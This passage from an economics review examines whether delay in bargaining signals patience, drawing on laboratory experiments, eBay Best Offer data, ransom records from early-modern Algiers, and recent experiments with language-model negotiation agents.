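Proposers knew their opponent's discount factor, so ignorance of the opponent's patience can't explain the result. But they may not have known how to use it. A discount factor of 0.9 matters only to a proposer who works backward from the last round and concludes that they should give away 90% of the money. Experimenters also have trouble measuring individual discount factors accurately.

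Kim and colleagues avoided the measurement problem by creating known differences in patience. They recruited 348 students at the University of California, Irvine, who each played ten games, bargaining over $50 through Rubinstein's alternating offers. The rounds followed each other within a single session, so there was almost no bargaining delay. But each refusal added to the payoff delay, the time until a player received any agreed money. In the main version, it added a week for half the players and a month for the other half. The experimenters assigned these delays at random and told both players about them.

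In two variants, they also postponed payments by an extra week, even when the players agreed immediately. The extra week applied to both players in one variant and to only one player in the other, which matched two weekly players. Each row of the table gives the average share that players demanded in their opening proposals.

| Who played whom | Average opening demands |
|---|---|
| Weekly against monthly | Weekly 54.1%, monthly 52.1% |
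| Weekly against monthly, with an extra week for both | Weekly 53.2%, monthly 53.2% |
| Weekly against weekly, with an extra week for one | With extra week 53.3%, without 51.9% |

The weekly players' advantage in the first row is statistically significant and grew with experience, but it remained small, at less than 3.5% of the sum. In the last five games, weekly players demanded 54.7% and monthly players 51.5%.

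Kim and colleagues attribute the small size of the effect to the popularity of equal splits, but the rules of the game also contributed. After every refusal, there was a 25% chance that the game would end and both players would get nothing. This risk was the same for both players and mattered much more than discounting over a week or a month. If all the subjects discounted at 20% a year, like the impatient type in the running example, Rubinstein's formula would give a weekly player 58.5% when proposing first and a monthly player 56.3%, a gap of about two percentage points. Without the risk of termination, the shares would be 81% and 19%.

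The gap between the groups was about as large as the theory predicts at that discount rate, although both groups demanded less than predicted. If the students discounted at 50% a year, the theory would predict a gap of about five points, and the results would fit it less well.

When both players had to wait an extra week, the average advantage disappeared, but it remained significant among proposals that demanded more than half. The advantage may therefore depend partly on money being available immediately, in which case it would be weaker in negotiations where payment always comes weeks after signing.

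The third row is evidence of present bias. An extra week added to every outcome shouldn't matter to someone with a constant discount rate, but it does matter to someone with present bias. A player without the extra week has to give up money today to refuse an offer, whereas a player with it gives up money next week for money the week after. The delayed player can therefore hold out more easily, and the opponent seems to have recognized this.

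Fairness may also partly explain this result, since a player who gets paid later may feel entitled to more than half. If it were the whole explanation, the players who got paid sooner should often have offered the other player more than half. They did so in only about 9% of their proposals in the first five games and 4% in the last five.

Kim and colleagues also measured the patience of some of their subjects after the bargaining. More patient people had made slightly higher opening demands, but almost none of the correlations were statistically significant. This is a problem for the signalling explanation, because waiting can reveal patience only if patient people behave differently from impatient ones. But the measurements may have been inaccurate, and the experimenters had deliberately made refusals risky to discourage signalling. Their experiment instead tests whether people known to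 be patient get better terms.

### Three ways of making refusal costly

*Discounting in finite time bargaining experiments* (Heggedal and McKay, 2024) compared a shrinking sum, later payment and a real wait between rounds. In the laboratory, 300 students in Oslo and Copenhagen each played ten games. For half of them, a rejected offer reduced the value of the sum to a player by 40% or 60%. For the rest, it delayed a player's payment by a week or a month. Another 100 people played online and had to come back a week later for the next round.

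The games lasted two or three rounds. The table shows the share that the opening proposer offered to the other player.

| Cost of refusing | Game | Predicted offer | Average offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking sum | Three rounds, impatient responder | 16% | 43.4% |
| Shrinking sum | Two rounds, impatient responder | 40% | 42.3% |
| Shrinking sum | Two rounds, patient responder | 60% | 45.4% |
| Later payment | Three rounds, monthly responder | 10.9% | 44.5% |
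| Later payment | Two rounds, monthly responder | 83.6% | 46.4% |
| Later payment | Two rounds, weekly responder | 87.0% | 49.5% |
| Real week between rounds | Three rounds | 9.5% | 44.4% |
| Real week between rounds | Two rounds | 89.3% | 45.6% |

In theory, the number of rounds should greatly affect the opening offer because the last proposer can demand nearly everything. Adding a third round makes the opening proposer, rather than the responder, the last to propose. With later payment, the opening offer should have fallen from 84% to 11%, but it fell only from 46% to 45%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Few subjects seem to have reasoned backward from the last round or trusted their opponents to do so.

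Making the responder more patient raised the average offer by 3.1 percentage points, both with a shrinking sum and with later payment. In each case, two of the four statistical tests detected the effect. With later payment, the theory predicted a rise of 3.4 points, so subjects responded to patience by about the predicted amount, although their offers were far from the predicted levels. With a shrinking sum, the rise was far below the 20 points the theory predicted.

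Subjects refused 12 to 23% of opening offers when refusal shrank the sum, and 28 to 36% when it delayed payment. Heggedal and McKay suggest that subjects in the later-payment games were less sure how patient their opponents were. When the sum shrinks, the experimenter sets a discount factor that everyone knows, but only the player knows how much they mind waiting a month for payment. One would expect more refusals with later payment if private information about patience causes delay.

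But refusing also cost much less in the games with a delay. When the sum shrank instead, refusing cost a player at least 40% of the later amount. A week's delay cost about 13% and a month's about 16%, judging by the subjects' own choices between earlier and later money. People may simply have refused more often because they had less to lose.

The version with a real week between rounds had a similar refusal rate, 29 to 36%. It is the most realistic of the three, but attrition was 42% in the three-round games and 53% in the two-round games, and a computer filled in the missing responses.

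### Equal splits

About half of all opening proposals in the experiment by Kim and colleagues were exactly equal splits. Players accepted close to 75% of opening proposals, and those who reached agreement needed only 1.3 rounds on average. Fairness is an obvious alternative to patience as an explanation of who gets what. People may dislike unequal divisions or expect others to refuse them.

Binmore, Swierzbinski and Tomlinson (2007), in *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model*, gave players unequal discount factors and found that learning, rationality and fairness all affected the outcome. Subjects' opening proposals tended to shift in the direction that would have paid best given the previous period's agreement. To explain how far the proposals shifted, the researchers had to add a bias toward refusing inequitable offers.

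An equal split isn't necessarily generous, though, since a selfish player who worried about refusal could reasonably have offered one. In the games between weekly and monthly players, monthly players accepted about 95.5% of the equal splits weekly players proposed. Proposing one was therefore worth at least $23.88 on average, slightly more than the $23.76 weekly players earned, even before subtracting for delayed payment.

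Weekly players nevertheless proposed fewer equal splits as they gained experience. Monthly players also became somewhat less willing to accept them. Kim and colleagues think this suggests that players were signalling their own patience and inferring each other's. That is possible, but players might also have been experimenting, or copying demands they had faced in earlier games.

An equal-split norm would greatly shorten the waits that the signalling models predict, because looking patient would bring a smaller reward. In the running example, recognition as the patient type raises a bargainer's share from one third to two thirds, and it takes 3.5 years of silence to deter an impatient type from bluffing. Suppose it raised the share only from 51.5% to 54.7%, the gap between monthly and weekly players' demands late in the experiment. A silence of

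ln(54.7/51.5) / 0.2 ≈ 0.30 years

or under four months, would then be enough. Predictions of very long standoffs therefore assume that bargainers will accept very unequal terms once they know who is more patient, and laboratory subjects seldom do.

### What a slow refusal reveals

The experiments so far vary the cost of waiting. Konovalov and Krajbich (2023), in *Decision Times Reveal Private Information in Strategic Settings*, studied what people infer from how long an opponent takes to answer, and found that slow refusals revealed weakness.

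A seller offered a voucher that was worth nothing to the seller and between 0 and 100 units to the buyer, and only the buyer knew its value. If the buyer refused the first price, the seller could offer a second, but any gains from a deal at that stage shrank by 20%. In equilibrium, the seller opens at 45, buyers with values above 75 accept, and the seller lowers the price to 37.5 after a refusal.

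The equilibrium doesn't account for how long the buyer takes to refuse. But people usually decide slowly when two options seem almost equally good. Psychologists describe this with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence about the options until it favors one strongly enough. A buyer who values the voucher at 35 gives up only 5 units by refusing a price of 30 and can do so quickly, while a buyer who values it at 50 gives up 20 units and is likely to hesitate. A seller who notices the hesitation can infer that the buyer would probably pay more.

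In one experiment, 90 subjects played two versions of the game, in varying order. In the visible version, the seller saw a message as soon as the buyer decided. In the hidden version, the seller learned nothing until an 11-second period ended. Everyone waited the full 11 seconds in both versions, so a quick answer saved no time. In another experiment, 66 subjects bargained with response times hidden, then set new prices for buyers who had refused earlier offers, this time seeing how long each buyer had taken.

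Buyers with higher values refused more slowly in both experiments. When sellers had the refusal times in writing, they asked slower buyers for higher prices, and 57 of the 66 subjects tended to do so. These sellers earned an average of 14.1 units from buyers who had refused an opening price, compared with 11.6 in the original bargaining without the times.

In the first half of the live experiment, neither side seemed to use response times. In the second half, sellers asked slower buyers for more, and buyers answered faster when the seller could see when they had decided. After a refusal, sellers in the second half earned 13.7 units in the visible version and 10.7 in the hidden one. By the second half, everyone had completed a task in which they watched buyers refuse in real time and set new prices for them. The instructions for the visible version had also drawn attention to the change. People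 can learn to interpret hesitation, but the experiment doesn't show that they do so without prompting.

In an online survey of 179 people, 44% said that when they bargain, they pay attention to how long the other person takes to respond. Only the size of the offer was a more common answer, and fewer people chose wording or body language. The survey didn't include a question about what people conclude from a slow response.

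Buyers' response times reflected their values even when sellers could see those times. In a simplified version of the game, Konovalov and Krajbich find that buyers whose response times are visible should all answer quickly, so that sellers learn nothing from their speed. The buyers in the experiment only partly managed this. Deciding faster leads to more mistakes, such as refusing a price one should have accepted, and the risk is greatest for a buyer who finds the decision difficult. This risk makes a quick refusal somewhat credible.

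### Hesitation and strategic delay

In Admati and Perry's model, a long silence shows that a buyer has little to gain from the deal, whereas in Konovalov and Krajbich's experiments, a slow refusal shows that the buyer has a lot to gain. Both inferences can be correct because what the buyer loses by taking time differs between the two settings.

On a $1 million settlement, a ten-second delay costs about six cents to a party that discounts at 20% a year and about two cents to a party that discounts at 5%. Neither would hurry to save so little, so a ten-second pause can't prove patience and can only show that the decision was difficult. A six-month delay costs the same parties about $95,000 and $25,000. A difficult decision rarely takes six months, and the impatient party has a strong reason not to wait that long.

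The experiments hid valuations, but the reasoning about hesitation should also apply to hidden patience. Rubinstein's screening offer makes the impatient type indifferent between accepting and refusing, and people tend to decide most slowly when they are indifferent. A patient type clearly prefers to refuse. Someone who wants to look patient should therefore refuse promptly and then take a long time to make a counter-offer.

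Delays of hours or days are harder to interpret. A reply two days later might mean that the other party was tempted by the offer, was busy, or wanted to look unconcerned. Konovalov and Krajbich point out that the hesitation pattern also appears in eBay response times, so it can persist when people have far more than 11 seconds to answer. They also note that people sometimes slow down on purpose, like a chess player in a strong position who doesn't want to alarm an opponent. When a player loses almost nothing by pausing, an opponent has little reason to believe the pause.

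### Holding out to look stubborn

Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer come closer to showing that people hold out to influence how the other side sees them. They ran Abreu and Gul's contest over who gives in first as a laboratory game, and included computer players that stuck to a fixed demand.

Besides imitating the computers, subjects made aggressive demands more often and stayed in conflicts longer than the theory predicts. They may have suspected that some of the other humans were stubborn too, a belief the experimenters couldn't control.

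This supports the idea that people will accept delay to build a reputation, but the reputation here is for stubbornness. Players in Abreu and Gul's contest already know each other's discount rates, so an opponent who holds out reveals nothing new about patience.

### When a pause changes what the buyer wants

A delay can also affect a negotiation without revealing anything about either side. Desai and Jindal, in *Getting a Break in Bargaining*, studied sellers who paused unexpectedly while bargaining over everyday products such as mugs and USB drives. In one version, the seller explained that an important phone call had come in. They ran three studies, some with students in person and others online with more than 400 American adults.

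According to *When Waiting Pays*, a summary from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, 64% of buyers in one experiment bought at a fixed price, compared with 87% when they bargained and the seller paused unexpectedly. Bargaining without a pause gave results similar to a fixed price. A 90-second pause sometimes also raised the price buyers agreed to pay.

Desai suggests that buyers may justify the wait to themselves by deciding that they must really want the product. They may also continue because they have already spent time on the purchase (the sunk-cost effect). Some buyers said they appreciated having longer to think. In each of these explanations, waiting changes the buyer's own attitude to the purchase, whereas in the signalling models it changes a bargainer's beliefs about the other side.

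When buyers knew about the delay in advance, its effect on purchases disappeared. This fits the idea that people have to explain an unplanned wait to themselves. It is also consistent with signalling, because buyers would learn little about a seller's eagerness from a pause the seller announced beforehand. But a phone call is weak evidence of patience, and signalling would not explain the share of the extra profit, an estimated 40% at most, that came from buyers valuing the product more.

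Evidence from real negotiations can be hard to interpret. If a buyer agrees to a higher price after a long pause, the buyer may have inferred that the seller is patient, or may have become more attached to the purchase while waiting. An experimenter could separate these explanations by asking buyers after the pause how much the product is worth to them and how long they think the seller could hold out.

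### A direct test of hidden patience

None of these experiments hides discount factors by design, so none directly tests the central claim that waiting reveals patience to an opponent who doesn't know it. Two other experiments come close but hide something else or use time differently.

Rapoport, Erev and Zwick (1995), in *An Experimental Study of Buyer-Seller Negotiation with One-Sided Incomplete Information*, hid the buyer's valuation from the seller but gave both players the same known discount factor. The seller made all the offers, and 48 students played 18 games each. With a discount factor of 0.9, the equilibrium they tested has the seller open at 24% of the highest possible valuation and cut the price by 24% after each refusal. The subjects' behavior did not support this equilibrium, and they followed simple rules of thumb. People may well learn something from a refusal without making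 the exact calculations that determine how long a delay must last.

In *Time is not money*, Ellingsen and colleagues (2009) hid the cost of a proposer's time from the responder, which is closer to private patience. But proposers invested this time in the trade rather than in waiting for an agreement, so it could not show how long they were able to hold out.

Kim and colleagues point out that their method could also create private information about patience. An experimenter could tell players whether each refusal delays their own payments by a week or a month, while telling their opponents only how likely each delay is. If refusals signal patience, players with week-long delays should refuse more often than players with month-long delays, and opponents should improve their offers after a refusal. Comparing these games with ones in which everyone knows the delays would show how much disagreement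 comes from hiding them.

To test Admati and Perry's kind of silence, the experimenter could also let a player who refuses an offer choose, before making a counter-offer, how many extra weeks to delay both players' payments. These extra weeks would have to affect weekly and monthly players differently, for example by counting each one as four for a monthly player. Otherwise both groups would lose the same amount by waiting, and the choice could not distinguish them.

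Such an experiment would probably need a lower risk of termination. With a 25% risk and a discount rate of 20% a year, even publicly known patience should change the opening proposer's share by only about two percentage points, so players would have little reason to signal it. Reducing the risk to 5% would raise the predicted change to about ten points.

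## Evidence from eBay and from ransom negotiations

Economists have estimated how delay affects the other side in millions of eBay negotiations and in the ransoming of captives from Algiers in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Delay is harder to interpret in these settings than in a laboratory, where the experimenter decides how much each player loses by waiting. A seller who takes two days to answer an offer may be patient, busy, or holding a rare item that several people want.

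### Slow answers on eBay

On eBay's Best Offer platform, a seller lists an item at a fixed price and a buyer can offer less. The seller accepts, declines or makes a counteroffer, and the buyer can then do the same. *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2018) released records of more than 25 million listings on which buyers made such offers. At the time, each side could make at most three offers, and each offer lapsed after 48 hours.

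Fong and Waisman used these records to study about 7.5 million first counteroffers by sellers and 1.9 million by buyers. Buyers took an average of 6.1 hours to counter and sellers took 5.4, although half of all counteroffers came within about an hour and a half.

Comparing fast and slow sellers could mislead, because the records leave out the photographs, the item's exact condition and the text of any messages. Slow sellers might have better items, and buyers might be responding to that rather than to the delay. Fong and Waisman therefore used an instrument, a source of variation in delay that should be unrelated to the negotiation they were studying. The instrument is how long the same seller took at the same stage of their previous negotiation, with a different buyer over a different item. A seller who spent little time online last week will probably be slow again this week, and the new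 buyer knows nothing about last week.

The analysis predicts each delay from the earlier one, then relates the buyer's response to the predicted delay. It also allows for fixed differences between people, so the estimates compare periods when the same seller was slower or faster than usual.

The method fails if whatever slowed the seller last time also affects the new buyer other than through the delay. For example, a seller clearing out an attic may list several worn items in a row, or a busy seller may write careless descriptions that put buyers off even when replies come quickly. The results hold when the earlier item comes from a different product category, when the party making the counteroffer sends no message, and when neither side is bargaining over anything else. These checks make a run of worn items a less likely explanation, but they don't rule out a busy month that affects everything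 a seller does.

The instrument also requires an earlier negotiation, which 66% of the sellers had but only 25% of the buyers.

The next table shows the reported effects of doubling a party's delay. The changes are relative, so a 6.3% fall means the buyer's counteroffer rate drops from 26.3% to about 24.6%.

| Other side's response | Buyer's usual rate | Change when seller's delay doubles | Seller's usual rate | Change when buyer's delay doubles |
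|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a counteroffer | 26.3% | −6.3% | 48.1% | −4.4% |
| Accepts | 14.6% | −2.4% | 28.1% | +5% |
| Declines | 56.1% | +3.3% | 22.7% | +3% |
| This negotiation ends in a sale | 30.0% | −4.4% | 47.8% | No clear effect |

These figures are probably somewhat too large for a doubling of delay. The regressions use the natural logarithm of delay, so their coefficients give the effect of making the delay about 2.7 times as long, and the reported changes equal those coefficients. Doubling the delay would have effects about 30% smaller, reducing buyers' counteroffers by a little over 4%.

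Delay had little effect on price. When a sale went through, doubling the seller's delay raised the price by about 74 cents, on offers that averaged $121. The buyer's delay had no clear effect. Buyers who made another offer conceded about as much after a long wait as after a short one.

A bargaining norm may help explain this. The 2020 version of *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* reports that players prefer to make and accept offers halfway between the two most recent ones. If most people follow this rule, a delay can change whether they keep bargaining but has little effect on the price they propose.

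### Why buyers leave and sellers settle

A long delay makes buyers and sellers less likely to keep making counteroffers. Buyers mostly decline instead, while sellers mostly accept. Fong and Waisman explain this by what each side would do if it stopped making counteroffers.

Suppose a buyer values a camera at $90, the seller asks $85, and looking for another camera would be worth $8 to the buyer. Accepting would be worth only $5. The buyer makes a counteroffer if there is a good chance of a much lower price. But a long delay suggests that the seller won't come down, so the buyer declines and looks elsewhere.

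Now suppose the seller values the camera at $60, has an offer of $70, and expects no other buyer. Accepting would leave the seller $10 better off than keeping the camera. If a long delay suggests that the buyer won't go higher, the seller takes the $70.

The explanation requires buyers to have better alternatives, lower valuations, or more patience than sellers. It also fits another pattern in the data, that receiving a larger concession makes buyers more likely to ask for another but makes sellers less likely to do so. Fong and Waisman could not test which of the three differences is responsible, because the records contain too little information about the people and the products.

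Buyers may also just lose interest while they wait. The seller's delay would then reduce sales without telling the buyer anything about the seller.

### Valuation, patience or lost interest

Fong and Waisman interpret their results through Cramton's 1992 model, in which traders who have little to gain wait longer. The model therefore implies that slow sellers value the item highly and slow buyers value it less. Either way, the other side has less reason to continue, which fits the fall in counteroffers.

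The eBay records do not include valuations, so the researchers used substitutes. They compared sellers' listing prices and buyers' first offers with the average price of similar items. As the model predicts, sellers with relatively high listing prices and buyers with relatively low first offers took longer to respond.

But these relationships are very weak. Going by the reported coefficients, a seller who asks 50% more than the going price takes only about 1% longer to reply, and a buyer whose first offer is 10% lower takes about 2% longer. In a six-hour wait, that is a difference of a few minutes, from which one could learn almost nothing about a particular person's valuation.

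The effects also appear for shorter-than-average delays and for items listed below about $30, where waiting costs almost nothing. Even on a $121 item, waiting 5.4 hours costs someone who discounts at 20% a year only about 1.5 cents, too little for the delay to prove that they are patient. Fong and Waisman acknowledge that ordinary discounting may not describe eBay realistically, and suggest that risk aversion or private deadlines could produce similar effects.

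There is some evidence that people consider why a reply is late. Waits of more than six hours had a smaller effect when the original offer arrived between midnight and 5 a.m., when the recipient was probably asleep. One would expect this if people treat an unavoidable delay as uninformative. However, someone who makes an offer at 2 a.m. is probably asleep for much of the wait too and so has less time to lose interest, which could also explain the smaller effect.

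Cramton's model also doesn't fit some eBay negotiations. It predicts at most two offers when a deal is possible, but 13.7% of successful negotiations took three or more.

Fong and Waisman say they cannot tell whether a delay signals a party's valuation or its patience. A seller might infer from a buyer's slow reply that the buyer has little to gain or that the buyer can wait, and either inference could lead the seller to accept. They also cannot show that anyone delays on purpose, because the records include when a party sent an offer but not when the other party read it.

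Their instrument isolates delays unrelated to the current negotiation, such as those caused by spending less time online. It can therefore show how people respond to a slow opponent, but it too cannot show whether patient people choose to be slow.

### Patient buyers and hesitant sellers

Backus and colleagues measured patience more directly, by the shipping speed buyers chose after agreeing on a price. Buyers who chose slower shipping tended to get lower prices.

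This is some of the best field evidence that patience helps a bargainer. But the seller cannot see the shipping choice during the negotiation, so a patient buyer must get the better price by behaving differently, perhaps by refusing more often or waiting. The shipping choice is also an imperfect measure of patience, because a buyer who doesn't much want an item has little reason to pay for fast delivery and would also hold out for a low price.

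Response times in the same data suggest that many delays reflect hesitation. Cotet, Zhao and Krajbich (2025), in *Deliberation during online bargaining reveals strategic information*, analyzed about a million of the exchanges. As offers rose from 20% to 100% of the listing price, sellers' median time to accept fell from 2 hours to 0.8 hours. As offers rose from almost nothing to 70%, their median time to refuse rose from 1.3 hours to 1.8 hours. People took longest over close decisions, as they did in the laboratory experiments on response times.

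Sellers who receive good offers might have better items or more experience, so Cotet and colleagues also ran an experiment on eBay. They made 3,586 offers for trading cards worth roughly $10 to $20, varying the amounts more or less at random. Higher offers again sped up acceptances, by almost exactly the same proportion as in the older data. The estimate for refusals was also similar, but too imprecise to be conclusive.

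For offers between 60% and 90% of the listing price, sellers became less likely to accept as time passed, and only 0.13% of acceptances came in the last of the 48 hours. If slow sellers were waiting for a better offer, they should have accepted more often as time passed and no other offer arrived, especially just before the deadline.

A slow refusal is therefore a sign that the offer was nearly good enough. Sellers who took longer to refuse a first offer were more likely to accept a second offer of the same size. But buyers were less likely to make a second offer after a slow refusal, as if it were bad news.

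Buyers' reactions to slow refusals are a problem for the signalling interpretation of the eBay results. In a signalling equilibrium, people draw correct inferences from delay on average, but after an outright refusal on eBay, buyers either draw the wrong inference or stop bargaining for some other reason. Fong and Waisman studied slow counteroffers, which may well mean something different from slow refusals, but the same discouragement could contribute to both results.

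Cotet and colleagues tested whether slow refusals discourage buyers because buyers are impatient. If slow refusals drove impatient buyers to other sellers, those buyers should have been more likely to make an offer elsewhere in the same product category within a day, but they were less likely. The discouraging effect also wasn't clearly stronger for goods people buy on impulse. The tests are weak because the data don't identify the exact products, and the reason slow refusals discourage buyers remains unknown.

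### Ransoms in Algiers

Pirates based in North Africa seized crews and coastal villagers and sold them as slaves, many in Algiers. Two Catholic orders sent missions from Spain to buy captives back, using alms and money that families had raised for particular people. Ambrus, Chaney and Salitskiy (2018), in *Pirates of the Mediterranean*, used the records of 22 missions between 1575 and 1692, covering 4,680 ransomed captives. One entry from 1667 describes Juan Antonio Sandier of Valladolid, aged 41, whom the negotiators freed after 15 months for 160 pesos, 50 of which came from family or friends.

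The slave owners did not know how much money a mission had brought for a particular captive. The negotiators could leave that captive behind to suggest that they had little to spend. Waiting was a serious step because missions came only about every three years.

The ransom records contain written evidence of deliberate delay, which the eBay records lack. Negotiators had instructions to put off ransoming the captives they most wanted and to "pretend to not be interested" in them. In one sixteenth-century record, a scribe noted that the mission had left some captives behind because their owners asked too much.

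Ransoms were about 1% lower for each extra year in captivity. This comparison could overstate how much delay lowered ransoms, because the orders may have waited longer to free captives they valued less. It could also understate it, because owners who overestimated a captive's value may have held out longer and eventually received more.

Ambrus and colleagues therefore used distance as an instrument. Missions left from Madrid or Seville and sailed through three Mediterranean ports. News of a capture travelled overland at no more than about 13 kilometers a day, and the family's money then had to travel back. Captives from towns far from all five cities waited longer for reasons unrelated to the bargaining. Using only the delay caused by distance, they found that an extra year lowered the ransom by about 6 to 8%. If a captive like Sandier missed a mission and waited three more years, his ransom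 would fall from 160 pesos to about 126.

Ambrus and colleagues conclude that most of that fall came from what owners inferred from the delay. Aging or poor health could explain some of it, but an extra year of age at capture lowered the ransom by only about 1%, and historical accounts suggest that owners generally took care of captives they hoped to sell.

The instrument would fail if distant families were poorer or sent less money for other reasons. In the 876 cases with a known, usable amount, the researchers found no relationship between distance and money sent, and the effect of delay was about the same size. The instrument would also fail if owners knew that a captive came from a remote town and allowed for slow news. The researchers found no sign of this, and distance from Algiers itself predicted neither the length of captivity nor the price.

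As on eBay, the estimate measures a response to delays whose cause the other side could not see. Many first refusals in Algiers revealed nothing about how much the negotiators were willing to pay. Ambrus and colleagues also fitted a bargaining model to the data. They estimated that the money for 31% of captives had not arrived in time for the first mission, and that the negotiators turned down the first price for another 26%. Late money therefore accounted for more than half of the captives left behind, but owners still lowered their prices because they couldn't tell which captives these were. The model implies that about 14% of the potential gains from trade were lost to delay.

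The model assumes that both sides discounted at the same known rate, so the hidden information is again the valuation. This is plausible in Algiers, where moneylenders' rates were public. Owners also dealt with the same two orders for generations, so they could learn how patient the orders were, but they had to find out each time how much money had been raised for a captive. The prices alone cannot confirm the assumption, because an owner who decided that the negotiators were willing to leave a captive for another three years would also have lowered the price.

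### What completed deals leave out

The Algiers records include only captives whom the missions freed. They can show that captives freed later cost less, but they leave out those who died, were sold elsewhere, or had owners who never lowered the price.

This can make delay look more effective than it was. Suppose two owners each ask 160 pesos and the negotiators refuse both. Three years later, one owner asks 120 and the negotiators accept, while the other still asks 160 and they refuse again. The average asking price has fallen to 140, but the record contains only the sale at 120. Ambrus and colleagues point out that they wanted to estimate how delay affected the price of captives who were eventually ransomed. That is a legitimate question, but a family deciding whether to wait would also have needed to know the chance of never getting the captive back.

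Slower sellers on eBay get slightly higher prices in completed sales, but delay lowers their expected revenue. Doubling the delay makes a sale to that buyer 4.4% less likely, so the seller's expected revenue from the buyer falls by about 4%. This loss can be measured because the eBay records include failed negotiations. Completed sales alone would suggest that delay benefits the seller.

### What it would take to isolate patience

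The length of a single delay cannot distinguish the two house buyers from the earlier example, because each loses about $2,000 a year by waiting. One has a 5% discount rate and $40,000 to gain, and the other has a 20% rate and $10,000 to gain.

A change in the price could in principle separate patience from valuation. If the seller cuts the price by $5,000, waiting costs the first buyer $2,250 a year and the second $3,000. The increase in each buyer's cost of waiting equals the discount rate times the price cut, whatever the valuation. A researcher who varied offers at random, as Cotet and colleagues did, could use this difference. But the delays would have to be long enough for discounting to matter, and the researcher would need to know when each party had read the offer, to distinguish deliberate waiting from absence.

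Differences in the cost of waiting would also help, if they were unrelated to the value of the deal. Ambrus and Chaney's 2010 draft of *Pirates of the Mediterranean* reports that differences in bargaining costs between locations help explain differences in outcomes. Nautilus' *How to Negotiate Like—or Against—a Pirate* describes a study of 179 Somali hijackings in which pirates with the means to delay a settlement got higher ransoms. The sellers gained from delay in these hijackings, while the buyers gained from it in Algiers. But well-organized pirates may also have captured more valuable ships, and a shipowner could probably tell how well organized they were.

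A test can show that waiting reveals *hidden* patience only if the cost of waiting is private, as in the laboratory test suggested earlier. An online marketplace could charge randomly chosen sellers a daily fee until their item sold. It could tell some buyers which sellers were paying the fee, and tell other buyers only that some sellers were. If the buyers who know who is paying respond to a delay as strongly as the other buyers do, they must be reacting to something other than what the delay reveals about the fee.

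## What experiments show about patience in AI bargainers

Companies have begun to let AI agents negotiate for them. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) gives the example of Walmart, which uses agents from the firm Pactum to negotiate contracts with thousands of suppliers. These agents run on language models. A language model loses no money by waiting, so any patience it shows comes from its training or instructions and may have little to do with how long the company it represents can afford to wait.

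### Economic and strategic patience

Liang and Xu distinguish two discount factors for an agent that bargains on behalf of a company or person, which they call the principal. Economic patience reflects how much the principal actually loses from delay. Strategic patience is the discount factor the agent is instructed to apply to each round. The two are normally the same for people who bargain on their own behalf.

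The discount factor an AI agent is told to use can greatly overstate the real cost of delay, because a round may last only seconds. On a $1 million deal, an agent told to use a discount factor of 0.9 treats a ten-second round as if it cost $100,000, while a company that discounts at 20% a year loses a few cents. Even if human review and approval put a full day between rounds, each day would cost the company only about $550.

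The principal can freely change the agent's strategic patience by editing one number in a prompt, so an opponent who saw that number would learn how the agent is likely to bargain, but not how long the principal can wait.

### Negotiations with known discount factors

Liang and Xu (July 2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between language models. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o-mini; Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash; and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-14B.

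In each negotiation, a seller can make a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer can resell it for $60. They bargain over the quantity and the total payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand will be high, at around 80 units, or low, at around 40. The agents alternate offers for up to ten rounds, and each refusal multiplies each side's eventual profit by that side's discount factor. Both agents' prompts include both discount factors, so each agent knows how patient the other is.

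In the main block of 2,160 negotiations, each AI model bargained with a copy of itself. The negotiations took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the benchmark equilibrium. In that equilibrium, a buyer who moves first settles immediately. When the seller moves first, a high-demand buyer accepts and a low-demand buyer refuses and counters, much as the impatient and patient types do in Rubinstein's 1985 solution. The models didn't reproduce this screening. As sellers, they opened by proposing about 60 units on average, halfway between what the two types of buyer need.

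| Buyer's and seller's discount factors | Average rounds | Share of possible surplus before discounting | Share after discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 3.39 | 95.2% | 74.7% |
| 0.7 and 0.9 | 3.09 | 96.1% | 63.8% |
| 0.4 and 0.9 | 2.63 | 95.0% | 61.2% |
| 0.9 and 0.4 | 2.82 | 95.5% | 65.3% |

Delay used up between 21% and 34% of the possible surplus, which is the difference between the last two columns. That range reflects the discount factors in the experiment more than what companies lose. Two extra rounds reduce a side's profit by 19% at a discount factor of 0.9 and by 84% at 0.4. A principal whose agents exchange offers in seconds would lose almost nothing. Liang and Xu describe the discounted figures as a stress test.

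The models responded weakly to discounting. They settled faster when one side was impatient, and in a separate test, removing all mention of discounting from the prompts raised the average from 3.39 rounds to 4.02. But a buyer with a discount factor of 0.4 keeps only 16% of its profit if agreement comes in the third round, so an average of 2.63 rounds is still surprisingly slow.

Stated patience also affected how the two sides divided the surplus. When the buyer's discount factor was 0.4 and the seller's was 0.9, buyers got 40% of the surplus, compared with 13% in the benchmark. With a patient buyer and an impatient seller, buyers got 71%, compared with 91% in the benchmark. The more patient side got the larger share, but the split was much closer to equal than the theory predicts, as in the experiments with human subjects.

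Four factors in Liang and Xu's design together explain only 15% of the variation in shares: the discount factors, the buyer's demand, who moves first, and whether the model is a flagship, mid-tier or baseline one. Liang and Xu report that the discount factors account for 90% of this explained variation, which is about 14% of the total.

The company that made the model matters a lot, but the four factors leave it out. Across the same set of discount factors, buyers got an average of 70% when both agents were Qwen models, 50% when both were Gemini models and 40% when both were OpenAI models. A seller who inferred a buyer's patience from its demands could easily mistake a Qwen agent for a patient one.

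Persistence can be an equally misleading sign of patience. Negotiations between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini lasted 2.46 rounds on average when GPT-5.2 was the seller and 2.03 when the roles were reversed. GPT-5.2 also earned more as a seller, $931 against $680. Both arrangements used the same discount factors, so the longer negotiations reflected which model was selling rather than how patient it was instructed to be.

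### Setting an agent's patience by prompt

If a principal can choose its agent's strategic patience, it might gain by setting it higher or lower than its own economic patience. Liang and Xu tested this by giving one agent a discount factor of 0.9, 0.7 or 0.4 while its opponent stayed at 0.9. They then calculated the value of each result to a principal whose true discount factor was 0.9 or 0.7 per round.

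When the seller's true discount factor was 0.9, all nine models did best on average with the honest setting. When it was 0.7, seven of the nine did better by overstating their patience at 0.9. This is roughly what one would expect if opponents concede to sellers who seem patient.

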